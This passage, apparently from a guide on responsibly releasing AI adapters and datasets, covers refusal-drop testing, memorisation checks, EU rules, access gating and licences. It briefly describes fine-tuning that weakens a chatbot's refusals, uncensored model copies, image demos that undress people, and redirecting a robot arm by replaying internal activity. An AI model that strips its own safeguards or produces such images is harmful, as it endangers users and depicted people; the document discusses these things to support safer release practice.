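Kuang and colleagues answered N/A because they had trained "lightweight" adapters for reward scoring on public mathematics benchmarks. Calling the adapters lightweight does not help justify the answer, but the other reasons are good. The scorer also worked on programming tasks, but it is hard to name a crime that requires a better way to choose among candidate programs.

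A likeness adapter supplies the missing step, the ability to depict a particular person. It probably adds the most for private individuals. An image generator may have been trained on thousands of pictures of a film star and be able to draw her passably without an adapter, but it can't draw a particular schoolteacher at all. Even if the person agrees to the adapter, as an actor might for a film, open release lets strangers put that person into any scene they like, so gating would be reasonable.

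Most image adapters can be released without gated access. Examples include one that draws maps in the style of old sea charts and one that makes pictures of cells look as if they came from a particular microscope.

### Does it matter that users need the base model?

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* answers Yes to question 11, partly because users must obtain the robot models' weights separately, under those models' own licences. Users of any adapter, probe or sparse autoencoder must likewise obtain the base model's weights separately under its own licence, and this includes users of the likeness adapters on Civitai.

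An add-on that needs its base model to work is protected only to the extent that the base model is hard to get. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, so needing it stopped practically nobody. If the base model's developer checks who downloads it, that check also limits who can use the add-on, but only until the developer drops the check or somebody leaks a copy of the model. The protection is strong only when outsiders can't get the weights at all, as with a probe for a company's secret model, which is useless to anyone without access to that model.

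Because an add-on is separate from the base model, its developers need not answer for everything the base model could already do. A student who publishes a poetry adapter for a public language model has not released the model's knowledge of chemistry. The base model's licence terms may still apply to the adapter.

The robot study has a better defence than separate weights, which is that anyone able to overwrite a robot's internal activity while it was running could probably just send it different commands. Its researchers acknowledge that such an intruder might redirect the robot's arm, and they did this themselves with a real arm by replaying activity recorded during another task. The arm pursued the recorded task instead of the one it had been told to do in all 26 trials in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. But these results came from the replayed recordings, not from the sparse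 autoencoders. The release therefore seems to add very little risk, and it helps other researchers find out why robots fail.

### Tests worth running before release

The appropriate amount of testing depends on the add-on. For a probe that detects the past tense, a sentence of explanation is enough. Adapters that change what a general-purpose chatbot writes deserve more care, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally and even with harmless training data.

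To check for this, authors can give both models the same public set of harmful requests and count the refusals. If the base model refuses 190 of 200 requests and the derived model refuses 170, the refusal rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, though with this sample size the true fall is probably between 4 and 16 points. Authors should also read some of the answers, since a model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. They should give both models harmless requests too, in case the derived model has begun to refuse ordinary questions.

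An adapter that makes a model refuse less often may add little misuse risk. For many popular open-weight models, other people have already published versions that refuse almost nothing, and a determined misuser would use one of those. The adapter is more likely to harm honest users who assume that it refuses as reliably as its base model, such as a school that builds a homework helper on it. Authors can often fix this by adding examples of appropriate refusals to the training data and training again. If they can't, they should report the drop in refusals prominently next to the download link.

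Kuang and colleagues' scorer doesn't need this test because the adapter is off while the base model generates text, so each answer comes from the unmodified model. Developers of such components can explain this in one sentence.

Capability tests matter when the training data come close to a dangerous subject. A team that fine-tunes a model on virology papers could run the original and fine-tuned models on the public biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A team with an adapter for repairing software could test whether it also makes the model better at attacking software. An adapter that translates recipes doesn't need a biology test. If a relevant score rises sharply, the team should look at what already available models can do before deciding whether to gate access.

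With image adapters, the main question is whether they make it easier to produce sexual or otherwise abusive pictures of real people. Authors can test this with an invented face to avoid harming anyone. They must not test whether a model can produce sexual images of children, because making such images is a crime in many countries, even for researchers. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a way to find out, without generating illegal images, whether someone fine-tuned a model on them, partly by inspecting the model's parameters. The researchers had yet to test this method in controlled experiments. For now, checking the training images against lists of known abuse material is more dependable.

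### Memorised and restricted training data

An adapter can reproduce its training data, and small datasets make this more likely because the model sees each item many times. Zhang and Xiong trained each of their style adapters on a single image. Releasing such an adapter is fine when the image is a crayon drawing that the artist has agreed to share, but it would be a problem if the adapter were trained on a patient's X-ray or a private letter.

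For text, authors can take 1,000 random training records, give the derived model the first few lines of each and check whether it continues them word for word. They should give the base model the same lines, since it may already have memorised well-known passages. If the derived model completes none of the records, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that this method could recover. More skilful prompting might recover more, so a clean result doesn't prove that the model leaks no training data.

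Some data providers restrict the sharing of derived models by rule instead of relying on tests. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told researchers who use its controlled-access human genomic data not to share generative AI models trained on those data with people outside the approved project. NIH is concerned that outsiders could recover information about the people who gave the samples. PhysioNet, a repository of medical records and measurements, tells users of its restricted hospital data to treat derived models as sensitive and, if they share them, to do so through PhysioNet under the agreement that covers the original data.

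Neither rule makes an exception for adapters. A 34-megabyte adapter trained on hospital notes comes under the same restriction as a complete model, even if the base model is public and a memorisation test found nothing. The restriction is meant to protect privacy and honour the agreement with the data provider, so it applies even if nobody could use the model to commit a crime.

Authors should read the data agreement before training, when they can still choose other data. If they can't share the weights, they can usually publish the training code and the results. They can also train a second version on public or synthetic records so others can check that the method works.

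### European rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said that it regards people who modify a model, for example by training an adapter, as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or large-scale risks. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

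Training a research adapter takes far less compute than this threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Training an adapter for it on 10 million tokens takes at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold.

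If modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those in the Act's highest risk class. Modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes.

These guidelines determine who has to do the paperwork and don't measure misuse risk. A likeness adapter that took 15 minutes to train is also far below the threshold. Authors therefore can't justify answering N/A to question 11 by pointing out that they aren't providers under the AI Act.

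A newer EU rule has, since 2 December 2026, banned "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures without their consent. According to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the ban covers AI systems designed to make such images and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. An image editor built for innocent purposes can therefore fall under the ban if its maker has done nothing to prevent this use.

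The ban applies to AI *systems*, and it is not yet clear whether an adapter file counts as one before somebody builds it into a working program. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes the worry that the ban will fail to cover the tools it is aimed at, because they are often models and demonstrations on a hosting site rather than finished apps.

An online demonstration is easier to classify, because it is a working program that anyone with a browser can use. AI Forensics, the European nonprofit where Bouchaud and Semenzin work, tested such demonstrations on Hugging Face in June 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that seven of the site's top nine image-editing models undressed a person in an AI-generated picture when asked to in plain words. Stan reports that only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation.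 In a July 2026 letter to Hugging Face, Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked what review the company carried out before such tools went public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also cited the researchers' finding that nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

Researchers often put up an online demonstration so that reviewers can try a method without installing anything. For an image-editing adapter, the demonstration may carry more risk than the weights, because people can misuse it without a graphics card or technical work. The researchers control the demonstration completely, so they can make it refuse uploaded photographs and offer a fixed set of example pictures instead. This takes an afternoon at most, and reviewers can still see how well the method works. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific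 research, but relying on that exemption for a public web page would be unwise.

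## Access controls: how they work, what they cost and when venues allow them

Some releases are still risky after their authors have removed the worst items and run every sensible test. Authors can then control who gets the files, with controls ranging from a checkbox to a secure computer system that the data never leave. Stricter controls stop more people, but somebody has to run them, often for years after the paper is published.

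*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges AI systems on a scale from fully closed to fully open. In between, developers can release a system in stages, host it on a website, offer it through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests) or let people download it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months while it studied the possible harms.

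How well gating works depends on where a release falls on this scale. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor use and cut off anyone who abuses the model, but nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Solaiman called gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable systems, because approved users can share their logins or pass on the files, but still thought it a useful barrier. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating on file-sharing networks about a week later.

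### Click-through terms and automatic approval

The lightest control is click-through acceptance, where visitors click to accept the terms on a web page before getting the files. This stops simple web crawlers but little else. Without a login, the site records little more than the click. But a click-through page needs no staff, and users who have accepted the terms will find it harder to claim they never saw them.

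Automatic approval requires users to identify themselves as well as click to agree. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, users of a gated dataset must log in and agree to share their username and email address with its authors. They then get the files at once, unless the authors choose to approve each request themselves. The authors can also ask for a country, an employer or an intended use, and download a list of everyone who applied, with the time of each request.

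With automatic approval, nobody checks the answers people give when they register. Someone can open an account with a new email address, falsely enter "University of Oxford" as their employer and start downloading a minute later. Automatic approval therefore stops people who won't leave a trace or can't be bothered to register, and only records the rest. The record is still useful because if the authors later discover somebody's home address in the dataset, they can ask every user to delete it. They can also block a user at any time without notice, although the user keeps anything already downloaded.

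After setting up such a gate, the authors only have to read the occasional email and keep the list of users private. Users have slightly more work. Hugging Face grants access to individuals rather than organisations, so each member of a ten-person laboratory has to apply in a browser. A program that downloads the dataset also needs a login token.

### Manual approval

With manual approval, each request waits until an author accepts or rejects it. This can stop people with implausible stories, but only if the authors check what applicants say. A careful author might look up the applicant on a university's website and write to the address given there instead of the one on the form. Manual approval can still let in a plausible liar, or an honest researcher who later leaves the files on an unprotected server.

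At ten minutes each, reviewing 300 access requests a year takes 50 hours, and a popular dataset may attract requests for a decade. The doctoral student who set up the gate will have left long before then. If nobody reviews the requests, nobody new gets access, including the people the authors wanted to help. Publishing under a laboratory's account is safer than publishing under a student's, because Hugging Face by default notifies the first five administrators of an organisation about new requests.

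Authors can let software accept or reject requests, for example by approving every email address from a list of known universities. That saves time but turns away independent researchers and the staff of small charities. It also lets in anyone who has borrowed a student's account.

A temporary gate is much easier to run. Hugging Face describes a common use of gating as giving early access to a research dataset before its wider release. A team that has found flaws in popular software could approve a few defenders by hand for three months, then open the dataset to everyone once the developers have issued fixes.

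### Credentialed access

PhysioNet, the repository of medical records that also restricts derived models, runs the best-known credentialing procedure in machine learning. Applicants for its most sensitive datasets prove their identity and name a reference, normally their supervisor if they are students. They also complete a course on research with human subjects and, for each dataset, sign a data use agreement that forbids them to try to identify patients or share the data. Anyone who meets these conditions can get access, even if they don't know the doctors who collected the data.

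This procedure stops people who won't give their real names, and it probably prevents a good deal of carelessness. Someone who has taken the research ethics course is less likely to paste a patient's notes into a public chatbot. The procedure is less effective against deliberate misuse, because people who intend to misuse the data can also pass the course. After approval, PhysioNet relies mostly on the agreement, which gives it grounds to exclude people who break the rules.

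Credentialing needs permanent staff, so few research groups could run it alone. They can instead deposit their data with a repository that already credentials users. This works well for hospital records, but a team with 10,000 recordings of telephone fraud may find no suitable repository.

### Secure research environments

The strictest control lets people use data without receiving a copy. In a secure research environment, also called a trusted research environment, approved users run their code where the data is held, and staff or software check the results before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues cite several examples in health research, including OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States.

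Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in 2003. *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) explains it as five requirements. Researchers must be trained and accredited, the project must be ethical and useful, and the data must not include names or other direct identifiers. The work must take place in a controlled setting, and somebody must check the results for personal information before they leave it.

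UK Biobank holds health data on half a million volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download the data with names and addresses removed. It opened a secure online platform in 2020 and in mid-2024 required nearly everyone to use it. Researchers could still download their results, however, and nobody checked whether those files contained the volunteers' records.

In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings. According to its review of the incident (UK Biobank, 2026), one came from a postgraduate who had used a colleague's login, and another from a temporary employee who had used a registered researcher's account. Neither was registered on the project whose data they took. Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought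 the data.

UK Biobank had approved the projects and signed contracts with the institutions, but this did not stop two people it had never approved. Checking the results before release would probably have caught whole tables of patient records. UK Biobank expects that with these checks such an incident "should no longer be possible", which seems too optimistic because someone can still photograph a screen or hide a few records in a results file.

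UK Biobank then closed the platform to all researchers, including those who had no part in the breach. In late October it was still waiting for official approval to reopen, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a University of Manchester notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening. Researchers who had planned a year's work around the platform lost about half of that work.

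UK Biobank also plans to deal with older downloads by making researchers confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, and by auditing some of them. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the incident that oversight should continue after a provider has granted access. That is surely right for medical records, but few people who release small datasets could afford it.

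Technical tools can help with this continuing oversight. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when a user suddenly downloads far more than usual, and planting fake records that no legitimate project would need. A provider can also hide a different watermark in each user's copy to trace a leak to its source. However, watermarks are hard to preserve when somebody edits the data, and the people behind the Xianyu listings had modified their copies before exporting them.

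A secure environment makes some research harder because its computers are cut off from most of the internet and users can't freely install software. Training a large AI model may also require a special computing cluster, and the provider may refuse to let the finished weights out because they could reveal the data. Jefferson and Smith count about 100 secure environments in the UK and report that the vast majority check results by hand. A research team should therefore look for an existing environment instead of building its own.

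For a model, the closest equivalent is hosted access. The researchers keep the weights on their own server and let others send requests, which they can log, limit or refuse. They have to pay for the server as long as they want anyone to be able to repeat their experiments.

### How common gating is

Most downloads of open-weight models are not gated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,875 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which accounted for about half of all downloads. In the first eight months of 2025, 2.4% of downloads in this sample were of models that required users to accept conditions, and another 1.2% were of models that also required users to share information about themselves.

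Longpre and colleagues say gating is increasing, partly because developers of major models such as Meta's Llama series now use it. Both shares were higher in 2025 than in the preceding years taken together, but the increase was not steady, since the share that required only acceptance was 3.3% in 2024. The figures also don't measure developers' reasons for gating, and a company may care more about its licence than about misuse.

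Gating is rare even for some releases that sound dangerous. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed 13 collections of requests for malicious code, which researchers use to test whether models refuse, and all 13 were open to everyone from the start. The review describes this as a gap, since a gate would at least slow down bulk copying. But most short requests are safe to publish, so open release seems reasonable for these collections.

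### What happens when people ask for data

Scientists in many fields have long used an informal version of manual approval, in which they state in a paper that their data are "available on request". Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested these promises in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They searched papers that 333 open-access journals had published in January 2019, and asked for the data behind the 1,792 whose authors had said they would share. Only 254 authors replied, and 122, or 6.8% of those contacted, sent the data.

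Other attempts have gone little better. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes an attempt to get the data behind 130 surgical trials. Five of the papers offered data on request, but none of those five teams answered. The researchers obtained data from four of the 130 trials.

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles and scientific data*, sending 16,000 emails from invented doctoral students to authors who had promised data on request. About 13,500 arrived, and 1,813 received a real reply. Nearly 95% of the replies were positive, so about one in eight of the delivered requests succeeded. One author who refused asked for $1,000 in cryptocurrency.

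In both large studies, authors left far more requests unanswered than they refused. Automatic approval would remove this problem because nobody has to answer. The figures are therefore a reason for concern only about gates that depend on a busy author to reply. They may also overstate the problem for authors who deliberately set up a manual gate on a dangerous dataset, since many authors in these studies had probably added "on request" only to satisfy a journal.

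Still, unsuccessful requests can cost users much more than the time spent applying. In an earlier example, a gate took an hour from each of 500 legitimate users, worth $20,000 in all. If only one request in eight succeeds, about 437 of those users get nothing. If each of them loses research worth just $1,000, the gate costs more than $400,000.

Some of this loss is visible in citations. Ibrahim and colleagues classified four million citation passages to find out how often scientists cite a paper to reuse its data. The odds that a citation was for data reuse were 46% lower when the data were available only on request than when they were public. The comparison controlled for journal, year and field, but not for every difference between papers. Authors with useful data may be more willing to publish them, which could explain part of the gap.

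### Who gets a reply

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned names and universities to their invented students to measure how each affected the reply rate. Authors replied to 14.7% of emails from a student with a white English identity and 12.1% of those from a Black South African student. Requests from universities in England got more replies than requests from South Africa (14.4% against 12.5%), as did requests from a university ranked around 150th in the world compared with one ranked below 1,000th (14.5% against 12.4%). Whether the student wanted the data for a journal article or a course project made no detectable difference.

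These gaps are small in percentage points, and even the most favoured students usually got no reply. But the gaps are unrelated to misuse risk, since the emails differed only in who seemed to have sent them. The bias arose in deciding whom to answer, as authors who replied were about equally generous to everyone. A team with a manual gate can reduce this kind of bias by publishing its criteria, answering every request within a set time and recording its refusals.

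If a language model decided on requests, none would go unanswered, but the decisions might still be biased. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) asked five models to play a professor who receives requests for articles, unpublished datasets or a CV. In a pilot test with one request at a time, every model approved every request. When the models then had to choose between two people from different countries, the three large ones (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) favoured people from poorer countries, while the two small ones (Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B) favoured people from the Global North (roughly, the richer countries).

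The forced choice is unrealistic for a dataset, because giving one person a copy doesn't stop others from getting one. The pilot is more relevant to gating. A model that approves everyone is just a slower form of automatic approval, and may give the authors a false sense of security. But the pilot's requests were all ordinary, so it doesn't show whether the models would have rejected a suspicious one. Anyone who wants a model to screen requests should first test it on made-up fraudulent requests, and have a person review each refusal.

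None of these studies measured how many misusers a gate kept out. The drawbacks of gating are therefore much better documented than its benefits, which is one reason to be sceptical of gates on low-risk data.

### What NeurIPS allows in its datasets track

NeurIPS has a separate track for papers about evaluation and data, now called Evaluations and Datasets. The track's call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026) requires datasets to be accessible to reviewers at submission "without a personal request to the PI" (principal investigator). NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if they aren't. Datasets for accepted papers must be public by the deadline for the final version.

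In the track's FAQ, NeurIPS (2026) makes one exception, for credentialed access that is "necessary for the public good", for instance because medical data are ethically sensitive. The access procedure must already be established, be open to a large section of the public and provide the data quickly, and somebody must guarantee to maintain it for many years. NeurIPS names PhysioNet as a good example. Authors declare the gate when they submit, and NeurIPS checks whether it is necessary, open and efficient. NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if its authors use the exception to limit access for other reasons.

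A gate that depends on the lead author's approval almost certainly fails these conditions. Automatic approval on Hugging Face comes closer because it is immediate and open to anyone with an account, but the authors would still have to show that the public good requires the gate. A secure environment would also be hard to justify, because its users never receive the data and may wait weeks for permission.

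Authors who only need more time can also keep a dataset private during review. Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle, two of the hosting sites that NeurIPS recommends, can create a private link that only reviewers can use. The dataset must be public by the final version, or NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings (NeurIPS, 2026). A private link can therefore give software developers a few months to fix a flaw, but it does not protect against misuse after publication.

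Reviewers of a gated dataset shouldn't have to reveal their names to its authors, so NeurIPS suggests that authors give them a private link or the login details for a shared account.

### Private test sets

NeurIPS has a different rule for authors who keep some test questions secret so that companies don't train on them. They may do this if they describe the private set in the paper and their main contribution is the part they publish. The published part may include a test set collected in the same way as the private one, which makes leaks easier to spot. If a model correctly answers 90% of the public questions but only 70% of the equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

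Researchers who release a risky benchmark can't offer a private test set as their safeguard under question 11 if the public part contains similar questions, because keeping the test set private does nothing to prevent misuse.

In this track, gating a whole mathematics benchmark to prevent leaks would probably count as gating for the wrong reason. It is better to publish most of the questions and keep a sample private. The authors then have to test new models on the private sample themselves for as long as they want its scores to be useful. Testing a company's model over the internet also sends the private questions to that company.

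### Satisfying the safeguards item as well

Under question 11, NeurIPS gives access restrictions as an example of a responsible safeguard for high-risk releases, but in its datasets track, authors must justify them as an exception. A team that gates a dangerous dataset could answer Yes to question 11 and still have its paper rejected without review, while a team that publishes everything to satisfy the track could have to answer No.

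The two requirements conflict less often than this suggests. Most datasets are not high-risk, so their authors can publish them openly and answer N/A. Filtering and usage terms also count as safeguards under Question 11, and they leave the data public. A team with 2,000 model answers about fraud could remove the 50 that contain complete instructions, publish the rest and answer Yes.

Withholding a dangerous part should be acceptable if the paper would be worth publishing without it. NeurIPS states this explicitly only for private test sets, but the same reasoning applies to dangerous material. A benchmark that would not be useful without its 50 most dangerous items is a poor fit for the NeurIPS track.

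If the whole dataset needs protection, the authors should find a repository with an established access procedure before they submit. They can then use the same facts to explain under question 11 what harm the gate is meant to prevent, and in the submission form why the gate is necessary, open and fast. NeurIPS's only example of the public good concerns medical data. Preventing a serious crime surely serves the public good too, but authors who rely on this would be wise to ask the track's chairs first.

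These access rules apply only to this track. A paper whose main contribution is a new method rather than the data belongs in the main track.

### Which control for which risk?

The right control depends on who might misuse the release and how much damage a single leaked copy would do. A download gate becomes nearly useless once one approved user posts the files publicly. If a leak would be disastrous, authors should keep the data in a secure environment or not release them.

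| Situation | Suitable control | Who has to run it |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, galaxy measurements, most adapters | None | Nobody |
| Test questions that might leak into training data | Public questions plus a private test set | The authors, while they report private scores |
| Offensive language that careless users might take out of context | Click-through terms | The hosting site |
| Material that might tempt casual misusers, or that users may later have to delete | Automatic approval with identity recorded | The hosting site, plus someone who reads the emails |
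| Detailed harmful model answers that only a few specialists need | Manual approval under published criteria | A laboratory or institute |
| Medical notes and other sensitive personal data | Credentialed access | A permanent repository |
| Genetic records linked to health, or data at the upper Biosecurity Data Levels | Secure environment with checks on results | A funded institution with specialist staff |
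| Working instructions for mass harm | No release | Nobody |

Authors should choose a control that somebody can keep running for as long as people are likely to want the data. For example, two students who can't promise to answer requests for more than a year shouldn't set up a permanent gate that requires manual approval. They could remove more of the risky material and publish the rest openly, or give the dataset to an institution that will still exist in ten years.

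## Licences and usage terms: what they achieve

Nobody has to administer a licence, so even two students who can't review access requests can use one. They can attach it in a minute, and legitimate users lose only the time it takes to read. A licence sets out what people may do with a file and perhaps gives somebody grounds to act against those who break its terms, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading or using the file.

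### Kinds of terms

Most common licences deal with copying, credit and money, and have little to do with misuse:

| Kind of licence | Examples | Main condition | Does it forbid harmful uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | CC0 | None | No |
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0, CC BY | Keep the notices and give credit | No |
| Share-alike or copyleft | CC BY-SA, GPL | Share modified versions on the same terms | No |
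| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | No commercial use | Only if they are commercial |
| No derivatives | CC BY-ND | No sharing of modified versions | No |
| Use-restricted | RAIL, Llama and Gemma terms | Avoid a list of named uses | Yes, if they are on the list |

A non-commercial licence is a particularly poor safeguard because it doesn't prohibit someone from making fake nude pictures of a classmate for fun, but does prohibit a small company from selling a detector for such pictures.

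The best-known use-restricted licences are the RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses) family. The RAIL licence for Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to break the law, deceive others or discriminate, among other things. It also forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", as Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in their legal analysis, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Meta and Google wrote their own lists of prohibited uses for Llama and Gemma. Some of these terms protect the company's business rather than the public. For instance, Llama 2's licence forbade using the model's output to improve other companies' language models, a restriction Meta dropped in Llama 3.1.

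Use restrictions are still the exception. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found permissive licences on 307, including 223 with Apache 2.0 and 63 with MIT. Only 106 of the 500 models had documentation that mentioned a use policy, and 75 had no explicit licence.

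### What an adapter inherits

An adapter can inherit terms from its base model and from its training data. For *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a study of lie detection in language models, Jayabahu (2026) trained LoRA adapters that made Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B answer an "ally" truthfully and a "rival" falsely in a simple game. Jayabahu released the code and the combined results but not the weights, so no part of either model was distributed.

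Suppose Jayabahu had published the adapters too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes Gemma's terms, which require anyone who passes on a derivative of the model to include a copy of the agreement, which contains the use restrictions. An adapter trained on Gemma would most naturally count as a derivative. The Llama 3.1 licence makes Meta's use policy part of the agreement and requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". Putting an MIT label on either adapter would therefore mislead people, even if Jayabahu was happy to allow any use.

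Leaving out the base model's terms would matter less for an adapter than for a merged model. People who download a Gemma adapter still need Gemma, and will see the terms if they get it from Google's official page. A merged model already contains the base model's weights, so its users may never visit that page and may not learn about the terms.

It is unsettled whether a training dataset's licence binds the resulting model. The cautious course is to assume that it does, but this can rule out some combinations of dataset and base model. For example, a team that trains on share-alike text might have to release its adapter on the same terms as the text, with no added restrictions, while the base model's licence requires the adapter's licence to forbid certain uses. No licence would satisfy both. It is best to check for such conflicts before training.

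### Why a use policy clashes with Apache 2.0

Some authors choose Apache 2.0 because it is familiar, then forbid certain uses in the documentation. This contradicts the licence, which gives everyone broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the work. The licence lists all the conditions for redistribution, and none concerns the purpose. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no legal room for a separate use policy. If the policy forbids surveillance, a surveillance company can reply that the licence already permits it.

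Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, make up 96 of the 500 models in the count, nearly all under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but neither the licences nor the model documentation mentions it, so many users will never learn it exists.

Copyleft licences such as the GPL cause a similar problem, since they bar people from adding restrictions to modified versions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use. Authors who want binding restrictions have to choose a licence that contains them and give up the "open source" label. Those who keep Apache 2.0 can still say how they want their work used, but should call this a request.

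### How often terms survive

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models to software. They collected the records of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, where uploaders' tags listed the licences and the training data. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python files containing the names of 9,112 popular models. They analysed each file's structure to check that the program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left about 136,000 software projects. They identified the projects' licences with a program called ScanCode and used a set of rules to determine which pairs of licences conflicted.

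Under the rules, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and an application had a licence conflict. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, usually with use restrictions, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of machine-learning licences carried over to the application, compared with 25.3% of copyleft licences and 91.9% of permissive ones.

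The audit counts a conflict whenever an application omits the original terms of a use-restricted model it uses, so these figures don't show that a third of developers broke a licence. A program that loads Llama by name, for example, normally contains no copy of the model. Its users download the weights separately, under Meta's terms, and the developer is surely free to put the program's own code under MIT. Without the conflicts that depend on use-restricted models, the rate would be about 5%. Under two older sets of rules, designed for ordinary software, only 3.2% and 1.1% of the same links conflict. The tags can also be wrong. The audit does show that people who read only an application's licence will almost never learn of the restrictions on the model it uses.

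Changed labels on derived models are stronger evidence, because a fine-tuned model is a modified copy of its base model. Laufer and colleagues collected the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models and compared licence tags in 320,065 pairs of a model and one fine-tuned from it. The tags differed in about 48,000 pairs (15%). Most changes were from restrictive terms, such as those of Gemma, Llama and RAIL, to permissive or copyleft ones. Gemma licence tags most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions.

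The 15% covers all licences, including permissive ones with no use restrictions to lose, so restrictive terms may well disappear more often than that. On the other hand, an uploader may have picked the wrong tag and still included the full agreement. But uploaders of derived models don't generally document them with much care. Their documentation was on average about half as long as the original model's, so a warning that appears only in the documentation can easily be lost in the next version.

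Even simple licence conditions often go unmet. The MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences require users to keep the licence text and copyright notice with the work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked for both in 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Of the applications using the few models that had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

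The licence text is probably missing because Hugging Face lets uploaders choose a licence from a list, which creates a label but no file. Few owners who chose an "MIT" label would sue somebody for relying on it. But the missing text is a serious defect when a licence restricts use, because a label such as "openrail" doesn't list the forbidden uses. Authors can avoid this by putting the full terms in a file named LICENSE next to the weights or data.

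### Can anyone enforce them?

Terms that do survive may still have no legal force. Henderson and Lemley, writing mainly about US law, begin with copyright. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, so it has little force if nobody owns a copyright. The US Copyright Office protects only works with a human author. Model weights may not qualify, because developers choose the training data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of individual weights. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

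Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled computer programs, which courts protect even though they too are long strings of numbers that people can't read. They argue that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Courts have not settled the question.

A licence on an adapter may have a weak legal basis, but a licence on a hand-written benchmark has a much stronger one because people wrote the questions. The makers of a scraped dataset own little of what is in it. CommonPool's permissive licence, for example, could not give anyone rights to the photographs.

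Without copyright, developers would have to rely on contract law. US courts generally hold people to terms they have clicked to accept, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Other people often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original terms.

Federal copyright law can also override a contract that tries to recreate a right copyright law withholds. US courts disagree about when this happens. Many follow a 1996 appeal ruling, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, that left ordinary contracts enforceable. But in 2022 another appeals court ruled differently in a case brought by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions, but Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode its claim. Henderson and Lemley expect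 bans on building competing models to fare worst in court, and terms against harmful uses to do somewhat better.

They don't expect anti-hacking law to help either. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people don't commit computer fraud merely by misusing a system they are allowed to access. Someone who removes the safety filter from a downloaded model has lawful access to the whole model.

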